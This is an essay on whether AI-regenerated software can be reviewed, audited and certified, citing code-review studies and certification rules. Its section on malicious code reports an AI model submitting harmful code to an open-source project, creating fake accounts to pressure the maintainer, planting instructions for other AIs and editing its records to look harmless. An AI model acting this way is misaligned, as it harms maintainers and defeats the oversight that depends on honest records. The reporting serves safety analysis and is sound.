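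Both searches would miss some vulnerabilities, but the researchers could estimate how many with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the model finds 40 vulnerabilities, the experts find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The experts found 12 of the model's 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all the vulnerabilities, there are 100 in total, of which 42 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because a vulnerability that one searcher misses is often hard for the other to find too.

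If audited new versions had no more remaining vulnerabilities than audited old code, a team would have no security reason to prefer older code, and the choice would depend on the cost of auditing every version. If the old code still had far fewer vulnerabilities, years of use would have removed faults that the audit couldn't find, and each regeneration would reintroduce faults of that kind.

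## Can people oversee code that keeps changing?

Auditing every version takes a lot of people's time. In most software teams, someone other than the author reads each change before it goes into use, a practice called code review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists several purposes for it besides finding faults: spreading knowledge, training newcomers, keeping a team aware of its members' work and controlling what goes into the product.

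After an engineer reviews a colleague's change to an image reader, two people know how the program allocates memory, and either can repair it. The reviewer is also on record as having approved the change, so the company knows whom to ask if it goes wrong. Reviewers can also ask what a piece of code is for, which may expose a malicious change.

Regeneration makes some of this knowledge short-lived. Once a new version replaces the image reader, the reviewer's knowledge of how it works internally is out of date, but what they learned about GIF files and how other programs depend on the reader stays useful.

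### How much code a person can read

In 2009, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk reported that reviewing code at 200 lines an hour or slower was effective, with reviewers finding more than half of the faults. Even at 400 lines an hour, which research on inspections suggests is too fast, a team that regenerates a 200,000-line component every week would need 500 hours a week to read it, compared with half an hour to read a 200-line patch.

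The table assumes that each reviewer reads for 20 hours a week, since few people can concentrate on unfamiliar code all day.

| Code to read each week | Lines | Hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch | 200 | 0.5 | Under 0.1 |
| An image reader the size of giflib | 3,000 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| A large component | 200,000 | 500 | 25 |
| Bun | 535,496 | 1,339 | 67 |

On these assumptions, one person could keep up with 8,000 lines regenerated weekly, or about 35,000 regenerated monthly. An image reader is well within these limits. Components small enough to throw away, as Fowler advises, are also small enough to read. But splitting a 200,000-line system into 25 components reduces the amount to read only if the team regenerates a few of them at a time. Fowler designed his Phoenix tool to do this.

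The difference in line count understates how much harder a new version is to review than a patch. A reviewer who knows a component can compare a patch with what they remember of the surrounding code, but no reviewer is yet familiar with a newly generated version.

### Review at a company where AI writes most changes

Hardly any teams regenerate code every week, so the closest measurements come from teams that use AI heavily for ordinary changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

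| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The number of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. If the average change grew as much as the median one, the total number of lines to read rose more than fivefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to acceptance.

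Quality at the company did not drop suddenly. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects. The measures are especially weak for security. If vulnerabilities last 1,501 days on average, as they did in 11 open-source projects, people will find fewer than 1% of new ones within two weeks.

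### Are reviewers paying less attention?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had written for public projects on GitHub, a website that hosts code. They found that 61% had no recorded review. Of the changes with a recorded review, AI tools alone reviewed 59% and people alone reviewed 10%.

These figures are less alarming when compared with those for human programmers. In projects that received both AI-written and human-written changes, 29% of the AI-written changes and 35% of the human-written ones went unreviewed. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of each. But about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

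Researchers disagree about whether oversight is improving. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of accepted AI-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, about the same as for human-written changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed 400 repeat reviewers, suggests that people who do review AI-written code become less careful. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines, although changes waited 3.5 times as long for a review. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that approvals rose by 6.1 points between a reviewer's early and late periods.

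In *Habituation at the Gate*, approvals rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. This makes it less likely that approvals rose because AI models were writing better code. Both trends could be real if people are looking at more of the changes but spending less effort on each. Silent approvals grew at the company that He and colleagues studied, which fits this explanation.

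The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40% of AI-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. AI-written changes are independently reviewed more often than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author.

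Weekly regeneration would probably encourage careless approval. Most versions will work, and a reviewer who has approved 50 good versions of an image reader in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

### Understanding code that nobody wrote

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) tested how well 35 students, academic staff and software developers understood code they had generated with AI. On average, they finished a comprehension task 20% faster and found 11% more planted faults with code they had written themselves than with AI-generated code. The group was small, so chance may explain some of this difference. But participants who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

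These participants had written the prompts themselves shortly before the test. An engineer who gets a call at night about an image reader that a generator rewrote on Tuesday may never have seen the prompts or the code. They can ask an AI model to explain the code, or they can restore last week's version without having to understand the new one. Restoring it is often the best response, but it doesn't help if last week's version has the same fault or if the new one has already damaged customers' records.

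### How organizations have responded

The company that He and colleagues studied eventually let AI tools approve some changes with no person involved. The development shops that Tessl describes go further and never look at their code.

Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery, had too many possible vulnerabilities to review after it gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in June 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *A month with Anthropic’s Mythos left Rubrik rethinking remediation* (2026), the company rebuilt its review process instead of hiring reviewers. Engineers now see only findings that have passed several automatic stages, which account for Rubrik's business and likely attacks on it. Software fixes the kinds of vulnerability it can fix reliably, and people decide how to fix the rest. Rubrik (2026) was surprised by how much engineering went into "deciding what not to automate".

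Rubrik gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how many real vulnerabilities the automatic stages discard. Its process also repairs existing code, and repairs are easier to oversee than a complete replacement. The idea of reserving people's attention for cases where machines are unreliable would still apply to regeneration.

AI-written contributions have created more work for open-source reviewers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that many projects responded with policies that generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it and a person to be involved and accountable. Anthropic's Claude Code Security, which searches for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs, similarly requires developers to approve every change, according to Fortune (2026).

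Requiring a person to approve each change ensures that somebody is responsible for it, but not that they read it. At the company with the doubling target, people approved about half of all changes without a single comment.

### How good are AI reviewers?

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 known defects in 11 open-source Python projects to the changes that introduced them, then had AI systems review those changes. The best systems noticed about a third of the defects and a little under half of the severe ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist noticed only 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team could therefore be satisfied with a reviewer that misses almost all the defects in its code.

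Pereira and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers to help people, not to approve changes alone. But GPT-5.2 was the strongest of the named models they tested. Newer models have found thousands of vulnerabilities that people had missed for years, so a current model with a large enough budget would probably do much better.

AI reviewers also reject correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had six AI reviewers judge whether programs were correct. They wrongly accepted about 1% of the incorrect programs and wrongly rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. When the researchers also asked for an explanation and a repair, wrong rejections rose to 16.0%. The low rate of wrong acceptance doesn't contradict *CR-Bench-v2*, because judging a program against a stated task is probably easier than noticing one defect in a change to a large project.

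Suppose a generator writes 1,000 functions, of which 20 are faulty, and an AI reviewer with the lower error rates checks them. It rejects nearly all of the 20, along with about 104 good ones, so five out of six rejections are wrong. A human programmer would soon stop taking the reviewer seriously. A generator can easily rewrite every rejected function, so false alarms matter less when a team regenerates its code than when people write it. Missed faults still matter just as much, and a reviewer that caught only a third of them would leave 13 of the 20 in the code.

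Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different faults. Three reviewers that each catch a third of the faults independently would together miss 30%, but if all three miss the same faults, they would miss 67%. Programs from the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, so a reviewer based on the model that wrote the code may repeat the mistake that caused the fault.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI code review on sets of five short functions, each with one planted fault. Claude reliably caught textbook mistakes, such as an error in the rule for leap years. When finding the fault required knowledge of a specialized field, models caught anywhere from none to all of the faults, depending on how obscure the field was and which company's model did the review. One function estimated rates between known values by the wrong method. In all five attempts, the AI reviewer questioned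 whether the data were in order, overlooked the method and declared the function correct.

The test is too small to give reliable percentages, but it suggests that a team should use a reviewer from a different company than the one that made its generator, and should give that reviewer the specification. A second model can correct a mistake peculiar to the first, but someone has to specify for both models which method a particular business uses.

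In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments concerned defects in the code or ways to improve it, whereas human reviewers also discussed testing, asked questions to understand the code and passed on knowledge. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of the human reviewers' suggestions.

### Code written to do harm

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models' hacking skills in July 2026 when Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. In October, AISI (2026) reported that the model had also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. In its *Incident Report*, AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended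 on people being vigilant.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off the filters that normally block such behavior. The model was attacking somebody else's project to complete its task, so the incident is not evidence that a generator would sabotage an image reader its owner had asked for. It does show that a reviewer may have to consider why code is there as well as whether it works.

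Ordinary tests will probably miss a deliberately planted fault, and regenerating the code makes it harder for reviewers to find. If a ten-line patch to an image reader opens a connection to an unknown computer, any reviewer will ask why, but the same ten lines are easy to miss in a new version of 200,000 lines.

An AI reviewer can examine every line, but an attacker can target the reviewer too. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* warns that instructions hidden in the code can manipulate such tools, and in AISI's test the agent tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to find. Asking the generator about its intentions isn't reliable either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other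 companies' models gave similar results.

### Investigating a version that no longer runs

Suppose a company regenerates its image reader every week and discovers in June that somebody broke into a server in March. About a dozen newer versions have replaced the one that was running then. To find out what happened, investigators need:

- **The old code.** The company has to keep every version it used, as source code and as the compiled program. Even a 200,000-line component is only about 8 megabytes of text, so ten years of weekly versions would take about 4 gigabytes.
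- **Its provenance.** Besides the specification and test results that Fowler would record, investigators need to know which model, instructions and tools produced each version, and which person or system approved it.
- **A deployment log.** Investigators must know which version each server was running at the time.

With these records, they can run the attacker's picture through every saved version and learn when the company first became vulnerable and whether it still is.

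The records are useful only if nobody has altered them. In AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody publicly challenged its malicious change. A signed log makes such edits detectable. Each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, the next one no longer matches. The company also adds a digital signature using a secret key that the generator can't access, so an intruder can't recalculate the whole chain undetected.

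With complete logs, people can also check whether similar incidents happened elsewhere. After four incidents in its security tests, Anthropic scanned its saved records of other tests for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged records. Anthropic found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

Investigators must also confirm that the saved source code produced the program that was running. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different programs, because the compiler may include the time or a folder name. In a reproducible build, programmers remove such differences, so anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical program. If the result matches the program on the server, an auditor can be sure of having examined the source of the program that customers used. Otherwise, somebody may have tampered with the program.

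### The same prompt, different code

A company that keeps only the specification can't count on generating the same version of a program again. An AI model writes a program in small pieces, often a few letters long, and usually picks each piece at random from the likely candidates. If a program has 10,000 pieces and a second run has a 99.9% chance of matching each one, the chance of getting an identical program is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000.

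Even with the random choice turned off, a model can give different answers to the same question. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can change the result. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy service may group requests differently at different times, which can change the order of the model's calculations. When two candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, this may change which one the model picks, and all the text after it can then differ. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same question 1,000 times with random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. It then showed that more careful programming could make all 1,000 answers identical.

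A company that runs its own copy of a model could take the same care, but one that rents a model may find a year later that the supplier has changed or withdrawn it. Coding agents also read files, search the web and react to test results, and any of these may have changed since March.

In Kohl and Carro's example of the financial firm that loses $50 million, provenance records could identify the specification and the model behind the faulty version, but even perfect records might not explain why the generator chose that calculation. An agent's written reasoning may offer an explanation, but investigators should treat it with caution, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated.

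### Overseeing specifications and results instead

People can supervise complicated equipment without inspecting how it works. A hospital laboratory checks its blood analyzer by regularly running samples whose values it already knows, without reading the machine's code, and stops using the machine if the results are wrong. Supporters of regeneration can argue that software teams should do the same, with people responsible for the specification and the results, and AI for the code.

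The best argument for having people review the specification and tests instead of the code is that reviewers who have too much to read end up approving code they haven't examined. Suppose the specification and tests for a 200,000-line component run to 10,000 lines, of which 100 change in a typical week. At 400 lines an hour, a person could read them all in 25 hours and check each week's changes in 15 minutes. People would read the specification and tests thoroughly instead of skimming code that will soon be replaced, and what they learned would still be true of the next version. They would also watch how each version performed in use, as Fowler recommends.

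Reviewing the specification instead of the code saves time only if the specification is much shorter, which was not the case for the forecasting library that Treude describes. Important rules may also be missing from the specification, and then neither people nor AI reviewers will check for them.

Watching a program's results works well for failures that somebody notices quickly and can undo, such as a picture that appears upside down. But if a program secretly copies customers' data, its owner sees nothing wrong, so a person or another program has to search the code itself. In a program that reads images, people could concentrate on the few places where it writes to memory, opens files or could contact other computers.

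If programmers stop reading code, they may also get worse at writing specifications and at noticing when an AI reviewer is wrong. The laboratory's staff know what a plausible blood result looks like because they are trained in blood chemistry.

A company could test the approach by planting known faults in some of the versions awaiting approval, then removing those versions before release. Airports use a similar check, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage to see whether staff notice them. Some of the planted faults would be ordinary mistakes, some would break rules missing from the specification, and some would be hidden ways in for an attacker. Half the teams would read the code and half would check only the specification, the AI reviews and the results, with equal hours for both. About 100 planted faults in each half would be enough to distinguish a 50% detection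 rate from 70%.

The trial should last at least six months, to see whether people become less careful as they get used to approving good versions. It should also include drills in which engineers use only the records to find out why a version replaced weeks earlier failed. If the teams that never read the code caught as many planted faults as the teams that did, and found the causes of failures as quickly, the company could stop paying for line-by-line review. If the faults they missed were mainly backdoors, the company would still need people or independent tools to search the code for deliberate harm, even if it stopped other code review.

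## Can software that keeps changing be certified?

A company can decide that its engineers don't need to read every version, but an outside body must also approve software that helps fly an aircraft, controls a medical device or encrypts government data. Most of these bodies approve one version at a time.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate is an authority's formal statement that an identified version of a product, in a stated configuration, met a named standard on the evidence examined. JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices*, a guide for European evaluators, describes this as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security objectives. The authority doesn't promise that the product has no faults.

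One recent certificate covers a module that encrypts data and checks digital signatures for programs written in Go. US agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data need modules that meet FIPS 140-3, a standard that NIST administers with Canada's cybersecurity agency. NIST's *Certificate #5247* records that the Go module met the standard at level 1, the lowest of four, on April 27, 2026, after tests by the laboratory Lightship Security. The certificate expires in April 2031 and applies only while a program runs the module in its approved mode. NIST expressly gives no assurance about the strength of the keys that the module generates or receives.

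The certificate covers version 1.0.0 and doesn't automatically extend to any other.

### From a change to a new approval

Aviation has the clearest procedure for handling a software change. Most makers of aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) explains that the agency accepts this standard as one way to satisfy its rules.

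Suppose a cockpit display uses an image reader to show stored charts, and the maker wants to add a missing size check. It would go through these steps:

1. Engineers identify the approved version they are starting from and list each change, along with the problem it corrects.
2. They carry out a change impact analysis, which means working out what the change could affect, including code that stays the same but depends on the changed lines.
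3. They use the analysis to decide which reviews and tests to repeat, and then repeat them.
4. They summarize the results for the FAA, which can ask to see the underlying records.
5. They give the new version its own part number, so that maintenance staff can confirm which version an aircraft is carrying.

The size check affects one requirement about damaged files and perhaps a dozen tests. If the maker regenerates the file reader instead, the requirements and most of the tests carry over, but every line of code is new. Engineers have to review all of it, link each part to a requirement, and show that the tests exercise it.

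A new generator also counts as a change. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists new tool versions among what an impact analysis should cover. A team that switched to a newer AI model would therefore have to analyze the switch, even if the software's specification stayed the same.

A maker that installs the same software unchanged in another aircraft has much less to do. It can generally rely on the original approval if the software was approved at a high enough safety level and has no unresolved safety problems from earlier use.

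### A certificate for last year's code

If approval takes *A* weeks and a new version appears every *L* weeks, the approved version is *A*/*L* versions behind when the certificate arrives. If approval takes a year and the software is regenerated weekly, it is 52 versions behind.

The company could submit every version. After the first year, it would receive a certificate each week, but each would cover year-old code. That code would lack any fixes the company had made since, and an older AI model would have written it.

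Cryptographic modules have normally waited about a year. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, part of a project that tracks security certificates, shows the Go module on NIST's list by May 20, 2025. The module waited 200 days for a review to begin and got its certificate after 342 days. A module from Amazon took 377 days to reach the final stage, and one from Intel took 341. In the 342 days the Go module waited, a company that regenerated its module weekly would have produced about 49 new versions.

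Reviewers could not handle many companies that each submitted a new version every week. At 342 days per review, each company would have about 49 versions under review at once. Four companies would have 196, more than the 182 modules from all companies on NIST's *Modules In Process List* on November 24, 2026.

The wait is getting shorter. Of the 12 modules on that list awaiting review, eight had entered the queue since October 28. The other four, all from the chipmaker SK hynix, had been there since 2025. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on May 19, 2026, and Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, expected a certificate by the end of the year. Six months after submission, NIST's reviewers were resolving comments on the module. Even if approval now takes seven months, a module that changes weekly will have changed about 30 times before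 its certificate is issued.

Celi, Calis and colleagues admit in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that reviews have historically struggled to keep pace. They propose, in a draft NIST (2026) published in April, that laboratories submit test evidence in a structured, machine-readable form. This would shorten the queue, but each module would still need its own evidence and decision.

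Even a module that changes slowly can have a newer version by the time one is certified. Geomys, the company that maintains the Go module, reported in *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) that version 1.26.0 was already in NIST's queue when it announced the certificate for the previous version, 1.0.0. The newer version added a signature method designed to resist quantum computers and "various safety and performance improvements". Programmers can select 1.0.0 with a setting called "certified" or 1.26.0 with one called "inprocess". NIST was still reviewing 1.26.0 in mid-November, so an agency that must use the certified version had to do without the improvements.

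### What counts as a small change?

Under aviation rules, whether a software change counts as small depends on the impact analysis and on how dangerous a failure would be. The rules set no limit on how many lines a small change may affect. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. At levels A to C, the source code is part of the approved design, so regenerating it changes that design. At level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, the FAA does not count the source code as part of the design. A level D component would therefore be the easiest to regenerate, although the maker would still have to test each version against its requirements.

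The FAA approves some equipment separately from the aircraft that carries it. US regulations treat a change to such equipment as major, and require a new approval, if checking the change would take a "substantially complete investigation". Regenerating one small component of a large system might not require that much checking, but regenerating all the software in a device almost certainly would.

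The rules for cryptographic modules are more explicit. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) describes 12 kinds of submission, four of which matter most here:

- **Changes that don't affect security.** A laboratory confirms that nothing the standard requires has changed and repeats the relevant tests.
- **Vulnerability fixes.** A laboratory tests the fix and confirms that the company changed nothing else.
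- **Updates.** The company may change less than 30% of the module's security features. NIST applies the limit separately to algorithms, secret values such as keys, services, self-tests and security states. If a module offers ten approved services and two change, that counts as 20%.
- **Full submissions.** A module with larger changes counts as new, and a laboratory tests it from the beginning.

A company that regenerated a whole module would probably have to make a full submission, even if the module's list of services stayed the same. NIST counts any impact on a service or algorithm as a change, and new code for every service would very likely have some impact. The company might avoid a full submission if it regenerated only a part with no role in security, such as the code that formats log messages.

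The rule for vulnerabilities favors repair over regeneration. A company that fixes a buffer overflow by adding a size check can use the faster route, but one that regenerates the whole module can't, because the laboratory has to confirm that nothing else has changed. Once NIST approves a fix, it normally withdraws the vulnerable version's certificate, which gives customers a strong reason to install the repaired version quickly.

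NIST's rules also make it expensive to give every customer different code. A laboratory has to test each version separately if the versions compile to different programs, even when the changes don't affect security. A company that compiled a different program for each of its 1,000 customers would need 1,000 sets of tests.

The Common Criteria are an international framework for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. They allow a certificate to cover a changed product through a procedure called assurance continuity. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), which sets out the rules of Sweden's certification body, distinguishes between minor and major changes. For a minor change, the authority can extend the certificate through maintenance, which doesn't require a new independent evaluation. For a major change, evaluators examine the product again but can reuse earlier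 results that still apply. The developer writes an impact analysis report so that the authority can decide which process is suitable. According to CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the aim is to supply assured products "in a timely and efficient manner".

Japan's certification body, IPA, allows maintenance only if the developer can show without an outside evaluator that the change has not weakened the assurance. It also excludes new products derived from the certified one. A developer who uses maintenance repeatedly has to consider the total change since the original certificate, so a company could not regenerate a twelfth of its product each month and treat each change as minor.

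Full regeneration would probably require a new evaluation, because the evaluators searched only the old code for vulnerabilities. In stricter evaluations they also examine the source code directly. In all three systems, then, a company can regenerate its software, but it loses the shortcuts that make small changes quick:

| System | Quickest route for a small change | Likely treatment of full regeneration |
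|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Repeat the reviews and tests that the impact analysis identifies | Review all the new code, link it to requirements and test it again |
| FIPS 140-3 | Laboratory confirms that the change is limited and repeats some tests | Full submission as a new module |
| Common Criteria | Authority extends the certificate after reading the developer's report | New evaluation, reusing earlier results where possible |

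### Approving changes in advance

Some authorities let a company make certain changes without asking each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, reissued in August 2025, asks for three things in each plan:

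- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, with criteria that each change must meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact

The company can make changes that follow the approved plan without submitting another application, but changes outside the plan may require one.

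The guidance concerns products that contain an AI model, and a typical planned change is retraining the model on more data. A company could try to write a similar plan for regenerating source code. For example, a plan for a scanner's image reader could fix the interface and specification, require every version to match the old one on a million stored scans, and require a proof of memory safety. The risk assessment would be harder. A company that retrains a model knows which part of the device will change and can measure the result on a known task, but a regenerated program might change in ways that nobody thought to list.

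The FDA's separate 2017 guidance on software changes distinguishes refactoring, which tidies a program without changing what it does, from reengineering, which rebuilds it in a new form. The FDA regards reengineering as the broader and more complex change. Regeneration is closer to reengineering, so a company should not assume it counts as routine maintenance.

United Nations Regulation 156 takes a different approach for cars and other road vehicles. It applies in the European Union, Japan and many other places, though not in the United States. An authority approves the manufacturer's system for managing software updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer has to:

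1. record the old and new versions, with data for checking that nobody has altered them
2. identify which vehicles will receive the update and confirm that it is compatible with them
3. assess whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's safety or environmental approvals
4. obtain a further approval if it does

A manufacturer could therefore regenerate the image reader in an entertainment screen every month without asking an authority. If it regenerated the braking software, it would have to show that the new code left every approved characteristic of the brakes unchanged, or apply for a further approval. The authority relies on the manufacturer's process to identify which updates need further approval, but it still requires evidence about the brakes themselves.

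The US Department of Defense goes furthest toward approving a process. Before a military system may operate, a senior official must accept its security risks. This authorization traditionally lasts up to three years, and significant changes can require a new review. In February 2022 the department set conditions for a continuous authorization, which stays in force as long as the organization meets them. The organization must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and build its software through an approved process with automatic security checks. It can then release new versions every day. In September 2025 the department announced a broader plan to replace periodic paperwork with automation and constant monitoring.

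Continuous authorization is the best precedent for regeneration, but it suits some systems better than others. The official who accepts the risk can withdraw the authorization and belongs to the organization that will suffer if something goes wrong. Monitoring also works best for software on servers, where engineers can see a failure and restore the previous version within minutes, which they can't do for a cockpit display in flight or a pacemaker.

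The European version of the Common Criteria, in use since 2025, combines the two approaches. A developer can have its patching procedure evaluated together with the product and then use it for certain minor changes defined in advance. This again helps a company that makes small repairs more than one that replaces everything.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, not only those for high-risk uses. A manufacturer must show that its product meets the law's security requirements. For example, the product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and it must limit the ways attackers can reach it. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but some of the more sensitive kinds, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment.

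Only part of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies so far. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) dates the first obligations to June and September 2026. The June rules cover the bodies that will assess products. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most other obligations begin on December 11, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

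The law treats a change after sale as a substantial modification if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. A substantially modified product needs a new assessment. If someone other than the manufacturer makes such a change and supplies the result to others, that person takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

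This definition doesn't depend on how much code changes. According to the law's introductory text, a security update that reduces risk without changing the product's purpose is generally not a substantial modification. But a new feature that accepts another kind of input may be one, because it gives attackers another way in. If a company regenerates an image reader from the same specification, the reader's purpose and inputs stay the same, so whether the change is substantial depends on whether the new code affects compliance. The manufacturer can judge that only by testing the code. A well-tested regenerated reader might therefore avoid a new assessment that a ten-line feature would require.

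The European Commission published guidance on this and other questions on July 27, 2026. MLex's *Manufacturers, software developers, others receive EU Cyber Resilience Act guidance* (2026) describes it as non-binding, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that it changes no obligation or date. Courts and national authorities will therefore make the final decisions on unusual cases like regeneration.

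Products already on sale before December 11, 2027, have to meet the full requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date, so companies have a reason to keep changes to them small. The reporting duty applies to these products too, and a company can't avoid it by replacing a vulnerable version before the report is due.

For products that need an outside assessment, manufacturers can choose a route in which the assessor approves their whole quality system, including how they design software and handle vulnerabilities. They can then release products under that system, but have to tell the assessor about planned changes to it. A company could include its code generator and checks in this system. The assessor would have to decide whether the generator and checks together reliably produce compliant software, and might have to decide again whenever the company switched to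 a new model.

### Certifying the generator instead

That possibility leads to the boldest proposal for certifying software that keeps changing. An authority would approve a generator, a specification and a set of checks once, and the company could then use any generated version that passed the checks.

Supporters of regeneration compare AI generators to compilers, which aviation authorities generally don't approve. DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified, or formally approved for a particular use, only when engineers rely on its output instead of performing a step themselves. Engineers test the compiled program, so they usually don't need to qualify the compiler. They could likewise use an AI generator today without qualifying it, but they would have to review and test every version as though a person had written it, so they would save time writing the code but not getting it approved.

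To skip those reviews, they would have to qualify the generator. The FAA recognizes five qualification levels, based on the harm a faulty tool could do. A tool that could put an error into level A software needs the strictest level, TQL-1, while one that can only miss an error needs TQL-4 or TQL-5, the two least strict.

TQL-1 is demanding but achievable. SCADE, a commercial tool that Airbus uses, turns precise diagrams of control logic into C code. Its makers qualified the part that writes the code, so engineers can review the diagrams and skip much of the C review. The makers could do this because they had written requirements for how the tool should translate each kind of symbol, and could link its code and tests to those requirements. No one can do the same for a large AI model, because its behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no written requirement accounts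 for the value of any of them.

An AI model's output also varies. DO-178B, the previous edition of the aviation standard, allowed engineers to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. In 2003 the FAA's Order 8110.49 relaxed this for some tools whose output varies, as long as the variation does no harm and somebody can show that the output is correct. It kept the strict rule for tools that affect the final program loaded into the aircraft, such as code generators.

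A company that runs its own copy of a model could make the output repeatable, but this would add little evidence of safety. The generator would repeat its mistakes, and changing one word in the specification might still lead to a completely different program. A compiler's developers can explain how it handles every valid program, or even prove that it does so correctly, as CompCert's did. The company has only test results for its generator, from the specifications it has tried.

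Qualifying the checks is more promising. A checker can miss a fault but can't add one to the software, so the requirements are less strict. It can also be small and deterministic, particularly if it checks proofs. DO-178C's formal methods supplement lets engineers replace some of the evidence from reviews and tests with proofs. An authority could accept each version based on the checks, without approving the generator. Engineers would still have to show that the program works on the actual hardware, and provide evidence for any requirement the proof doesn't cover.

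Approving the checks rather than the generator also avoids repeated reviews as AI models change. If a company changes a qualified tool or its operating environment, the FAA expects a new impact analysis and possibly a new qualification. AI companies release new models several times a year and withdraw old ones. A company with an approved generator would have to keep using an old model, despite its weaknesses, or seek approval repeatedly. A company with an approved proof checker could keep it for many years and change the generator whenever it liked.

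### What evidence would be enough?

Authorities have so far moved toward faster decisions and approved processes, but they still require evidence about the software itself. NIST wants computers to handle more of the evidence, the FDA approves specific plans, and the Department of Defense requires constant monitoring. None of the rules described here lets a company replace evidence about the product with a history of its prompts and specifications. Kirsch said that allowing this is one of the developments that would change his mind. Developers such as Geomys and SafeLogic have adapted by offering a stable certified version while a newer one awaits certification.

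An authority that wanted to approve a generator together with its checks would need to know how often a bad version gets through. Let *f* be the share of generated versions with a serious fault, and *m* the share of those faulty versions that the checks miss. If the checks accept every good version, the share of accepted versions with a serious fault is

*fm* / (1 − *f* + *fm*).

If one version in ten has a serious fault and the checks miss 1% of the faulty ones, about one accepted version in 900 is faulty. A company that releases a new version every week would then have a 6% chance of releasing at least one faulty version in a year, compared with 1.3% if it released one every month.

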